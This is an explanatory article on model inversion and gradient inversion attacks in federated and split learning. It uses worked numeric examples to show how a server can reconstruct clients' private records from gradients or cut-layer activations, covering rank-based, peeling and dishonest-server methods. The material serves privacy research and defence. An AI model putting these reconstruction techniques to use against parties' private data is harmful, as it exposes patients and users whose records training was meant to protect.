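# Model inversion attacks on shared neural-network parameters, and how far splitting a network between parties limits them

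## What parties share when they train a network together

Model inversion is the reconstruction of data from something computed with it, such as a neural network trained on the data or the intermediate numbers that training produces. It is a practical threat when several parties want to train one network but cannot pool their records. For example, privacy law limits what hospitals may share with outsiders, and phone makers would like to train keyboards on what people type, which includes private messages and passwords. Two methods let these parties train together. In federated learning, every party (a "client") trains a copy of the whole network and sends the resulting changes to a central server. In split learning, the client runs only the first few layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. Both methods keep the raw data with the client but send out numbers derived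 from it, which an attacker can use to try to reconstruct the data.

### A network small enough to write out

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a small network might use two measurements of a patient to predict whether the patient has a particular disease (1 for yes, 0 for no). Its first layer has two units. Each unit multiplies the measurements by its own weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The second layer combines the two outputs into a prediction, using its own weights and bias. The weights and biases are the parameters, and this network has nine of them, six in the first layer and three in the second.

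Suppose the two measurements are 0.6 and 0.8. The first unit has weights 0.5 and 0.25 and a bias of 0, so it outputs 0.5. The second has weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, so it outputs 0.3. These outputs are the layer's activations. The last layer has weights 0.6 and 1 and a bias of 0, so the prediction is 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.6. The patient has the disease, so the correct answer (the label) is 1. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the prediction is. With squared error, it is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

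The gradient has one entry for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Backpropagation computes these entries from the end of the network to the beginning, using the chain rule of calculus. The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, which is also the entry for the last bias. Multiplying −0.8 by the activations gives the entries for the last two weights, −0.4 and −0.24. Multiplying −0.8 by the last two weights gives the gradient with respect to the two activations, −0.48 and −0.8. The six entries for the first layer follow from these: −0.288, −0.384 and −0.48 for the first unit's weights and bias, and −0.48, −0.64 and −0.8 for the second's. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its entry's sign, then repeats the procedure on other patients. Real networks use the same kind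 of arithmetic with millions or billions of parameters.

### A round of federated learning

A team at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with phones in mind. Each round begins with the server picking a random fraction of the clients and sending them the current parameters *w*. In the simpler version, FedSGD, client *k* computes the average gradient *g*ₖ over its *n*ₖ local examples and sends it back. If every client takes part and they hold *n* examples between them, the server then applies

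*w* ← *w* − η Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *g*ₖ

where η is the step size. A client whose only record was the patient above would send the server the nine gradient entries.

The client could instead take the step itself and return the changed parameters, *w* − η*g*ₖ, and the server would get the same result by averaging these. The client can then also take several steps before it reports, which is FedAvg. A client that makes *E* passes over its data in batches of size *B* takes *E* × *n*ₖ/*B* steps per round. With one pass and a single batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD. FedAvg was meant to save bandwidth, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication with it than with FedSGD. It also changes what an eavesdropping server receives. A FedSGD update is one gradient, taken at parameters the server has, while a FedAvg update is the sum of many steps, all but the first computed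 at intermediate parameters that the server never receives.

The server and the clients all see the whole network. The server also sees each client's update, but clients see one another's updates only as an average.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less, and that the server can discard it after use. Both points are true, but they leave open how much information the update still contains. In a footnote, they noted that if a model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user has entered. They added that the sum of many gradients from a dense image network is a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

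### A round of split learning

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, split the network between a client and a server. The client's last layer is called the cut layer. In the small example, the cut would fall between the two layers, leaving six parameters with the client and three with the server.

1. The client runs its layers on a batch of examples and sends the server the activations at the cut (many papers call them "smashed data") together with the labels. For the patient above, the message is 0.5, 0.3 and the label 1.
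2. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and backpropagates as far as the cut. It updates its own parameters and sends the client the gradient with respect to the activations, here −0.48 and −0.8.
3. The client continues the backpropagation through its own layers and updates them.
4. When another client's turn comes, that client first fetches the latest client part, as an encrypted file, either directly from the client that trained last or through a server that stores it.

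Gupta and Raskar showed that the procedure yields the same network as training on one machine, given the same starting weights and the same order of data, because the chain rule works the same wherever the computation happens. The server never receives the client part or the gradient of its parameters, and the clients never receive the server part. Supporters of the method therefore expected better privacy. But there is also a reason to expect worse privacy. A split-learning server receives a separate set of activations for every example, and a new set each time training returns to that example, while a federated server receives an average over a client's examples.

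Accounts differ on who knows the design of the client part. Gupta and Raskar wanted the server to control the architecture, and in their algorithm the server sends the first client a description of its layers. In *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020), the clients choose the architecture and the server does not know which layers come before the cut. An attack that requires the client's architecture is therefore realistic in the first version of split learning, but not obviously so in the second.

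Much of split learning's appeal was that it could save clients computation and bandwidth. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) compared it with federated learning for training an image classifier. With 100 clients, each client needed about 0.15 trillion operations under split learning and 29.4 trillion under federated learning. Split learning used more bandwidth per client with 100 clients (6 gigabytes against 3) but less with 500 (1.2 against 2.4).

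### Keeping labels, joining records, training in parallel

Plain split learning gives the server the labels, and in medicine the label may be the diagnosis. The U-shaped form avoids this by giving the client the end of the network as well as the beginning. The server runs the middle layers and sends their output to the client, which finishes the prediction, computes the loss against labels it keeps, and sends back a gradient so the server can continue backpropagation. As *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, that gradient still carries information about the labels. In the small network, if the client only computed the loss, it would send back −0.8 for this patient and +1.2 for a healthy patient with the same prediction, so the server could infer the diagnosis from the sign alone.

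Sometimes the parties hold different facts about the same people, an arrangement usually called vertically partitioned data. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a radiology centre with scans and a pathology laboratory with test results. Each runs its own first layers up to its own cut, and the server joins the two sets of activations and trains the remaining layers. Some papers, including *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), instead use "vertically partitioning" to mean cutting the network, whatever data the clients hold.

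Plain split learning is also slow, because clients take turns. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets them work in parallel and uses two servers. Each client sends its activations to the main server, which processes them separately from the other clients' activations, returns a gradient to each client, and updates the server part of the network with a weighted average. The clients then backpropagate through their own layers and send the results to the second server, called the fed server, which averages the client parts as in FedAvg and sends the average back to every client. In a second variant, the main server processes the clients one after another in random order and does no averaging of its own, to try to improve accuracy.

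The second server is there for privacy, because an operator running both servers would hold the client part and the server part, and so the whole network. Thapa and colleagues allow a single server only if it averages the client parts in encrypted form. The fed server is in much the same position as the server in federated learning, except that the updates it receives cover only the first layers.

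| Method | What a client sends | What a client receives | Who holds the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | Gradient for all parameters | Current parameters | The server and every client |
| FedAvg | All parameters after local steps | Current parameters | The server and every client |
| Split learning | Activations at the cut and labels, to the server; client part, to the next client | Returned gradient; client part from the previous client | No single party |
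| U-shaped split learning | Activations at the cut; gradient of the loss at the server's output | The server's output; returned gradient | No single party |
| SplitFed | Activations and labels, to the main server; update of the client part, to the fed server | Returned gradient; averaged client part | No single party, unless the two servers collude |

### Three targets under one name

Writers use "model inversion" for attacks on quite different objects, and results about one of them do not carry over automatically to the others.

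In its oldest use, "model inversion" means working back to the training data from a finished network that someone has released or put behind a query service. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, define it as recovering as much private information about the training set as possible, given a trained model and perhaps some prior knowledge. Such attacks go back to work by Fredrikson and colleagues on medical and face-recognition models. They often recover a typical member of a class, such as a face that the model would label with a certain name, rather than any particular photograph. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore reserves "model inversion" for the recovery of class representatives and calls the recovery of actual records "data reconstruction".

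Inverting an update is a narrower task than inverting a trained model, and the attacker has more information to work with. The attacker has a gradient, or a change in parameters, that came from one client's data in one round, and tries to recover the examples behind it. There may be only a few examples, and the attacker usually knows the exact parameters at the start of the round.

In split learning the attacker inverts activations, the output of the client's part of the network for a single example. That example need not be training data, because the network can stay split after training, with the client sending activations for each new scan it wants classified. *LightSplit* (2026) distinguishes attacks made during training from attacks on a frozen model in use. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a systematic review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, notes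 that an attacker who reconstructs a query succeeds even if the model never memorised the record. Defences that stop a network from memorising its training set therefore do not prevent this kind of attack.

All of these differ from membership inference, which tests only whether a given record was in the training set, and from property inference, which targets a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

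### Who attacks, and with what

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A dishonest server departs from the protocol, for instance by sending a doctored model in federated learning or a forged gradient in split learning. Clients can also be curious or dishonest. A client may be able to detect a dishonest server, but it cannot detect an honest-but-curious one, because that server follows the protocol.

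An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Oksuz and colleagues find these terms too coarse, because "black-box" can cover both a service that returns only a label and one that returns a full gradient. The terms also fit split learning badly, because the server has white-box access to its own layers but, as Pasquini and colleagues note, cannot even query the client's. It can only observe the outputs of the client's layers for inputs that someone else chose.

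Auxiliary data is data of the same kind as the private data, such as public photographs of faces when the clients train on faces. It need not overlap with the private set. In *SoK*, a systematic review of data reconstruction, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) grade auxiliary data by how close it is to the private data: no data at all, data from a similar distribution (faces in general), or data from the same distribution (other pictures of the people in the training set). An attacker who needs the closest kind must already have much of the information the attack is meant to recover.

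Secure aggregation, a common protection, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so these masks cancel in the sum. If the clients train on typed text, for example, the server can learn that somebody typed a word but not who typed it.

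A randomised algorithm *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *y* that differ in one record and any set *R* of possible outputs, P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*y*) ∈ *R*] + δ. When ε and δ are small, the output reveals little about any one record. Designers achieve small values by adding noise, which usually reduces accuracy.

### Scoring a reconstruction

For images, most researchers begin with the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, 10 · log₁₀(*m*²/MSE), where *m* is the largest possible pixel value, so a higher PSNR means the images are closer. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the images are identical.

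Exact recovery is a stricter test because the reconstruction must equal the original. For text, token recovery is the share of the original tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) that the attacker gets right, and document recovery is the share of whole documents reproduced exactly. The two can differ widely, and a reconstruction with a high token score can still contain a serious error. For example, an attacker who reconstructs "patient denies chest pain" as "patient reports chest pain" gets three of the four words right but gets the medical history wrong.

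Image scores mislead more often, and in both directions. *Beyond Gradients*, a 2022 paper on inverting updates, shows a reconstructed portrait with a PSNR of 21.13, which is in line with successful reconstructions elsewhere and corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 9% of the full range. Yet the facial features are missing. A viewer could guess the person's age and gender but could not identify them, because most of the matching pixels lie outside the face.

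The opposite error, in which a reconstruction scores badly but people can still recognise it, is more worrying for anyone relying on a defence. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) had five people judge each reconstructed image and found cases where the version with the worse PSNR and SSIM was the recognisable one. They also ranked 14 image classifiers by how much each leaked, using both the standard measures and human judgement. The rank correlation with human judgement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was only 0.29 for SSIM and 0.56 for the best standard measure, which compares whole sets of images. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) had called SSIM highly consistent with human perception, but it relied on tests of image quality, in which people judge how badly compression has damaged a picture rather than who is in it.

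An attack on a finished model produces images with no indication of which training image each one corresponds to, so Wen and colleagues match each to its nearest training image and report both the similarity and the share of training images that were matched. For one attack on a face classifier, the average SSIM rose from 0.08 to 0.35 as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, but the share of training images with a match fell from 100% to 7%. The rise in SSIM alone would be misleading, because a larger set offers more chances of a near match and the reconstructions resembled only a small part of the set.

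Even a faithful score needs a baseline, because an attacker with a collection of public portraits can produce a plausible average face before any client has sent anything. That face will resemble most of the private ones to some degree. Oksuz and colleagues therefore measure leakage as how well the attacker does with the extra signal minus how well the same attacker does without it.

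## What can be proved about the data in a gradient

The gradient from the small network above determines the patient's measurements exactly. The first unit's entries were −0.288 and −0.384 for its weights and −0.48 for its bias. Dividing each weight entry by the bias entry gives 0.6 and 0.8, the two measurements. The second unit's entries give the same result.

The same division works for any fully connected layer with biases, meaning a layer in which every unit takes in every input. Unit *j* computes *z*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ. Raising one of its weights slightly changes *z*ⱼ in proportion to the input which that weight multiplies, while raising the bias changes *z*ⱼ one for one. If *c*ⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to *z*ⱼ, the chain rule gives

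∂*L*/∂*w*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ *x*  and  ∂*L*/∂*b*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ

so dividing the first by the second returns *x*. The attacker does not need the label or any auxiliary data, and it makes no difference how many layers follow. The only requirement is that *c*ⱼ is not zero. The small network replaces negative sums with zero, a rule called ReLU that is very common in practice. Under ReLU, a unit whose output is zero has *c*ⱼ = 0 and reveals nothing about the example. A unit with a positive output "fires" on the example and reveals all of it.

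The division can also be applied to a later layer, where it returns that layer's input, the previous layer's activations. Many image networks begin with convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the picture, and have fully connected layers only near the end. A federated server can use the gradient of such a network to compute activations much like those a split-learning client sends at the cut, but it must then invert them. The division can recover the raw data only for a server that receives updates of the first layers, which includes the fed server in SplitFed but not the server in plain split learning.

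### How a batch mixes its examples

Clients usually compute a gradient over a batch of examples rather than one. The entries for each unit are then sums over the examples on which it fires, each with its own scalar:

∂*L*/∂*w*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ  and  ∂*L*/∂*b*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ

Suppose a batch contains two examples, *x*₁ = (0.2, 0.7) and *x*₂ = (0.9, 0.1). Unit A fires only on *x*₁, with scalar 0.5, so its weight gradient is (0.1, 0.35) and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives *x*₁. Unit B fires on both examples, with scalar 0.4 on *x*₁ and 0.2 on *x*₂, so its weight gradient is (0.26, 0.30) and its bias gradient is 0.6. The same division gives about (0.43, 0.5), a mixture of two-thirds *x*₁ and one-third *x*₂ rather than either example.

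An attacker who already has *x*₁ from unit A can recover *x*₂ exactly. *x*₁ contributes 0.4 × (0.2, 0.7) = (0.08, 0.28) to unit B's weight gradient and 0.4 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these contributions leaves (0.18, 0.02) and 0.2, and dividing the first by the second gives *x*₂ = (0.9, 0.1). The attacker needs to know the scalar 0.4, which a federated server can compute by running *x*₁ through its own copy of the network, provided it also works out the label.

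The scalars can also have opposite signs. If unit B's scalar on *x*₂ were −0.2, the division would return 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = (−0.5, 1.3). If the data are pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker can discard this candidate.

### The limit on isolated examples

An attack that relies on division alone recovers only examples that some unit isolates, as unit A isolated *x*₁. Unit *j* fires on an example *x* when *w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ is positive, which means that *x* lies on one side of a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). If an example is a weighted average of others in the batch, this value can be positive for the average only if it is positive for at least one of the others, so the unit fires on that one too. A unit can therefore isolate only a corner of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every example.

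Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, credit this bound to a 2025 paper by Diana, Nusser and colleagues, and give the growth rate for the number of corners. For *B* examples with *F* features, spread evenly through a ball, it grows as *B* to the power (*F* − 1)/(*F* + 1). With two features, the number of corners grows as the cube root of *B*, so a batch eight times as large has only about twice as many. With the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph, the exponent is 0.999 and the bound hardly matters. The bound is therefore most restrictive for tables with few columns.

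A corner point can be recovered only if the network also contains a unit whose boundary separates it from the rest of the batch. Boenisch and colleagues altered a network's weights so that its 1,000 units would fire rarely, and still recovered only about half of a batch of 100.

### Whole batches from the rank of the gradient

In *SPEAR*, Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024) recovered whole batches without any isolated example. Their attack starts by writing the layer's weight gradient as a matrix product, *G* = *D* *X*ᵀ. Each column of *X* is one example's input. *D* holds the scalars *c*ᵢⱼ, with one row per unit and one column per example. If the batch has *b* examples, *G* has rank at most *b*, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of at most *b* independent ones. The attacker can usually read the batch size from this rank.

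Standard software can factor *G* into two matrices *L* and *R* with the same shapes as *D* and *X*ᵀ, but many such factorisations exist. Dimitrov and colleagues proved that exactly one *b* × *b* matrix *Q* turns the factorisation the software returns into the true one, with *D* = *LQ* and *X*ᵀ = *Q*⁻¹*R*. The theorem requires *D* and *X* to have full rank, and the batch to be no larger than the number of inputs or the number of units. For 20 photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, it reduces the problem from 31 million unknown pixel values to the 400 entries of *Q*.

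The attacker can find the columns of *Q* because ReLU sets some entries of *D* to zero. In an untrained network, a unit fires on roughly half of all inputs, so about half the entries of *D* are zero. Suppose the attacker picks *b* − 1 units that do not fire on a certain example. Each of the matching rows of *L*, multiplied by that example's column of *Q*, must give zero, and these *b* − 1 equations usually determine the column up to its scale. The attacker does not know which units to pick, so they guess at random and discard any guess that produces a column of *D* with too few zeros. They then use the bias gradient to find the scale. Finally, they check the result by running the reconstructed inputs through the first layer and comparing which units fire with the zeros in *D*.

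With batches of 20, SPEAR recovered 99 of every 100 batches up to rounding error, including photographs of 720 × 720 pixels in under three minutes per batch. It used no knowledge of what images look like. But for a batch of *b* examples, a random guess succeeds with a probability of only about *b*/2^(*b*−1), so each additional example roughly doubles the work. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 guesses on average. With a layer of 200 units, the success rate fell to 63% at a batch size of 24, because more batches exceeded the researchers' limit of two billion guesses. They also proved that, given enough time, the method would recover much larger batches with high probability if the layer is wide enough. In that case, the gradient still contains all the data, and the protection comes from how long the search takes.

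*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) reduces that computation by replacing the guessing with an optimisation. It starts from random directions *q* and adjusts them to minimise the sum of the absolute values in *Lq*, which tends to produce columns with many zeros. Finding such sparse columns is known as dictionary learning. On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with a layer of 1,000 units, the attack recovered every batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 units, it recovered every batch of 150. The largest recoverable batch grew slightly more slowly than the width of the layer.

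These results weaken the first paper's advice to combine many clients' gradients by secure aggregation so that the effective batch becomes too large to search. The advice still holds for sums over thousands of examples, which are more than either attack has recovered, but a batch of 100 no longer offers the protection it seemed to in 2024. The attacks are more limited on tables, because both need a batch no larger than the number of inputs. A table of house sales with 18 columns would limit them to 18 records at a time.

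Neither attack requires a fully connected first layer if the attacker accepts an approximate result. Dimitrov and colleagues attacked the first fully connected layer of VGG16, a convolutional image network, with batches of 16 images. They recovered that layer's inputs almost perfectly (cosine similarity 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match), then used another attack to reconstruct the images from them. The results were closer to the originals than those from earlier attacks, but not exact.

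### A constraint that does not need ReLU

Both attacks depend on the zeros that ReLU produces, and some other activation functions produce none. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, studied what a gradient reveals under any activation function. They divided each unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as above. The result is always a combination of the layer's inputs, with coefficients that sum to one. In the two-example case, every such result lies on the straight line through *x*₁ and *x*₂, including (0.43, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.3). For a batch of *b* examples, the results lie in a flat space of *b* − 1 dimensions that also contains all the examples. An attacker can compute this space if enough units have non-zero bias gradients.

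For a batch of 16 images, the constraint reduces the unknowns in each image from thousands to 15. But it does not determine which points in the space are the real images, so Bouros and Liavas added it to gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts guessed inputs until they produce the observed gradient.

Their results were mixed. They scored images by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where lower is better. For CIFAR-10 batches of 64 in a ReLU network, one version with the new constraint scored 0.206, against 0.286 for the best earlier attack they tried. For batches of 32 from another image collection, the earlier attack did better, scoring 0.182 against 0.366, because at most ten units in the network's second layer were active and the attacker could not estimate that layer's space. The new constraint did better on that collection too when the network used an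 activation function that lets part of each negative value through. It did not always beat an older constraint that ignores the bias gradient, and each score is an average over only five batches.

### Recovering examples one after another

The subtraction in the two-example case is the basis of the attack that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi published in September 2026. They noticed that the same procedure decodes Luby transform codes, which protect files against lost data. The sender transmits many packets, each combining a random subset of the file's blocks. The receiver reads a block directly from a packet that contains only that block, then subtracts it from every other packet that contains it. This leaves some of those packets with only one unknown block, and the receiver repeats the process until it has the file. In the attack, the examples correspond to blocks and the units to packets.

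The server works through the gradient in rounds of calculation, all on a single message from the client:

1. It divides each unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient and merges results that coincide. Each distinct result is a candidate example.
2. It tests each candidate and rejects mixtures. For those it accepts, the test also gives the label.
3. It computes the gradient that the accepted examples would produce and subtracts this from what the client sent.
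4. It repeats the procedure on the remainder until it finds nothing new.

The second step matters most, because subtracting a mixture would corrupt everything that followed. The test uses the bias gradient. If a unit fires only on example *i*, its bias gradient equals the scalar *c*ᵢⱼ, and for a classifier trained with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) this is

*c*ᵢⱼ = (1/*B*) (Σₖ *p*ₖ *J*ₖⱼ − *J*ᵧⱼ)

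Here *B* is the batch size, *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to class *k*, *J*ₖⱼ is how fast the score for class *k* changes with *z*ⱼ, and *y* is the true label. The server can compute everything except *y* by running the candidate through its own copy of the network, so it tries each possible label. If the candidate is a real example, the true label reproduces the observed bias gradient exactly, and with randomly drawn weights the probability that a wrong label also does is zero. A mixture such as (0.43, 0.5) was never an input to the network, so no label should make the computed value match the observed one. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi argue this last point without proving a bound on false matches, but every label they recovered in their tests was correct.

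The convex-hull limit does not stop this attack, because once the server has subtracted the outermost examples, others become corners of the hull and some unit may isolate them. But the procedure needs at least one isolated example to start, and an unaltered network may not provide one. If each unit fired on each example independently with probability one half, a given unit would isolate an example in a batch of 100 with probability about 10⁻²⁸.

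Real data behave differently because images resemble one another. A unit fires on almost every image if its weights match the average image, and only on unusual images if its weights oppose that average, so the attack recovers unusual images first. In one batch of 256 images, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, after which no unit isolated any of the remaining 195. The images recovered early were visibly darker or otherwise unlike the rest. If the same pattern holds for medical records, patients with unusual records would be the most exposed.

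Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested an honest-but-curious server on eight datasets, using a two-layer network with 1,000 units in the first layer. The table gives the average share of each batch that the server recovered.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
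| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract reports 94 to 100% for ImageNet batches of up to 128, which is thus close to the best case. On handwriting, the attack almost fails at the same batch size. Even low figures can be serious, because the server can tell which of its results are genuine. At 17.5%, an ImageNet batch of 256 yields about 45 photographs, each exact and correctly labelled. SPEAR++ recovered no batches of 150 at the same layer width, although it was scored on whole batches and on a deeper network. A server that altered the first layer's biases recovered 98% of ImageNet batches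 of 300.

The attack requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, which rules out most image networks in their usual form. It also requires the client to send the gradient of a single step, as in FedSGD. The abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", but the tests of the honest-but-curious server used randomly initialised weights, so they represent the first round of training. It is not yet known whether enough units still isolate examples later in training. There is some evidence that the rank-based approach still works at that stage. Dimitrov and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and found that their attack on batches of 10 continued to work well, with a slight drop after about 1,000 steps.

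### Proof of recovery for tables of numbers

A person can often tell whether a reconstructed photograph is plausible, but a false row in a table of incomes may look as plausible as a real one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an attack that lets the attacker prove when a reconstructed record is genuine. The attack requires a dishonest server that chooses the network's parameters, and it takes several rounds of training with the same client and data.

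The server gives every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so the units' boundaries are parallel and cut the space of possible records into slices. The server also sets the later layers so that all their units fire on every record. As a result, a record contributes the same amount to the gradient of each first-layer unit that fires on it, apart from a factor the server knows. After correcting for this factor, the server subtracts one unit's gradients from its neighbour's. Records on which both units fire cancel out, leaving only those in the slice between the two boundaries. If that slice contains one record, the server recovers it by dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients.

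An earlier attack by the same group, published in 2025, used similar slices but could not distinguish a slice with one record from a slice with several. In the next round, the new attack cuts each occupied slice further and redraws the last layer's weights, which changes every record's scalar. Suppose a slice holding the two records from before first gave 0.4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ = (0.26, 0.30), and both scalars are now 0.3. If the new cut separates the records, the server gets 0.3*x*₁ and 0.3*x*₂, and the old result is a combination of these. If the records stay together, the server gets 0.3*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ = (0.33, 0.24), and the old result is not a multiple of this. Diana and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the old result is a combination of the new ones only if every new slice holds at most one record. The proof assumes that the records in the slice are linearly independent, meaning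 that none is a combination of the others.

They tested the attack on 2,048 census records, with 1,000 units in the first layer. It recovered all of them in 11 rounds, verified them in the twelfth, and produced no false records. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it information on how close together the records were. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not have told them apart. A batch of 2,048 records is far larger than the honest-but-curious attacks can handle, and the number of columns does not limit the batch size. But a client that inspected the model could detect the attack, because every unit in the first layer would have identical weights.

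### What changes with several local steps

All of these methods are strongest when the client sends one gradient, but a FedAvg update is a sum over several steps. If the client has a single record *x*, dividing the total change in the weights by the total change in the bias still gives *x* exactly, because each step's weight gradient is a multiple of *x* and so is their sum.

With more records, the division no longer recovers an example exactly if a unit starts firing on different examples partway through. Suppose unit A fires only on *x*₁ in the first step, with scalar 0.5, and in the second step fires on *x*₁ with scalar 0.4 and on *x*₂ with scalar 0.1. Over the two steps, the weight gradients sum to (0.27, 0.64) and the bias gradients sum to 1.0, so the division returns (0.27, 0.64), which is close to *x*₁ = (0.2, 0.7) but not equal to it.

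Subtraction is also harder when the client takes several steps. To remove *x*₁ from unit B's total, the server needs *x*₁'s scalar at every step, but it has only the parameters from before the first step. The later parameters depend on all the client's examples, including those the server has not recovered. The test that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use to accept candidates also assumes a single step, and they leave FedAvg to future work.

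Taking more steps affects the rank of the update much less. The change in the first layer's weights is still a sum of multiples of the same inputs, so its rank cannot exceed the number of examples. SPEAR also relies on zeros in the summed matrix of scalars, where an entry is zero only if the unit did not fire on that example at any step. Dimitrov and colleagues found that the pattern of zeros usually changes little while the client trains. With 20 images per client, their attack succeeded on 97% of updates after one step and on 90% after 50 steps. When clients with 150 images made 15 passes in batches of 30, SPEAR++ recovered good but not always exact copies from 92% of updates.

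The attack by Diana and colleagues degrades more, and it can no longer be certain that every record it accepts is real. They gave a client 1,024 census records and ran the attack for 30 rounds. When the client made one pass per round in batches of 512, which is two steps, the server recovered an average of 804 records and accepted 182 false ones. With five passes in batches of 128, or 40 steps, it recovered 259 and accepted about 27 false ones.

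## Why cutting the network should limit inversion, and what can be proved

The attacks in the previous section give a split-learning server nothing beyond the activations that clients already send. To get any closer to the data, the server has to undo the client part. The argument for cutting the network is that this is hard, and it makes three separate claims:

- The server does not have the weights of the client part and cannot feed it inputs of its own choosing.
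- No message in the protocol contains the full set of parameters.
- Activations carry less information about the input the deeper in the network they are.

Early papers relied mostly on keeping the model's details secret. Vepakomma and colleagues presented split learning as a way for parties to train together without sharing those details. Pasquini and colleagues, who later attacked split learning, described the expectation that this secrecy would prevent the server from running a standard model inversion attack.

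*Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. The team trained the same networks with split learning and with federated learning on three collections of medical images and two of hospital records. Split learning usually scored less than one percentage point below federated learning. They describe training as a function applied to private data. A federated server has both the function and its result, so it can try to approximate the inverse. They argue that an exact inverse is "quite challenging" to compute in split learning, because the server has only part of the function. They also see the client's part of the network as a compressor that passes on what the task needs and leaves out the rest.

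### Counting the numbers each record gives away

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the difference, assuming that privacy risk is proportional to how many numbers a client reveals per record in each round. In federated learning, a client with *n* records sends one update covering all *N* parameters, which is *N*/*n* numbers per record. In split learning, it sends *d* numbers for every record, where *d* is the width of the cut. The two methods reveal the same amount per record when *n* = *N*/*d*, and split learning reveals less to the server when a client has fewer records than that.

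| Data | Values per record | Width of the cut | Parameters in the network | Break-even, in records per client | Client's share of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images of tissue | 2,352 | 2,304 | 235,225 | 102 | 1.2% |
| Greyscale CT scans | 784 | 2,304 | 235,195 | 102 | 1.1% |
| Vanderbilt hospital records | 2,808 | 64 | 186,049 | 2,907 | 97% |
| eICU intensive-care records | Varies | 128 | 1,558,556 | 12,176 | 99.9% |

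Li and colleagues conclude that split learning suits small clinics, which may have few patients but valuable data on a particular disease. They add that the break-even rises quickly with the size of the network. For ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, they put it at over 44,000 records per site, with a cut 512 numbers wide near the end of the network. (The standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers at that point, which would make it about 11,000.)

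By this measure, federated learning was the more private method in their own image experiments. They divided the images among five clients, which gave each client about 18,000 tissue images. At that size, there are 13 numbers per image under federated learning and 2,304 under split learning. Even the smallest collection, of blood cells, gave each client about 2,400 images, far above the break-even of 102.

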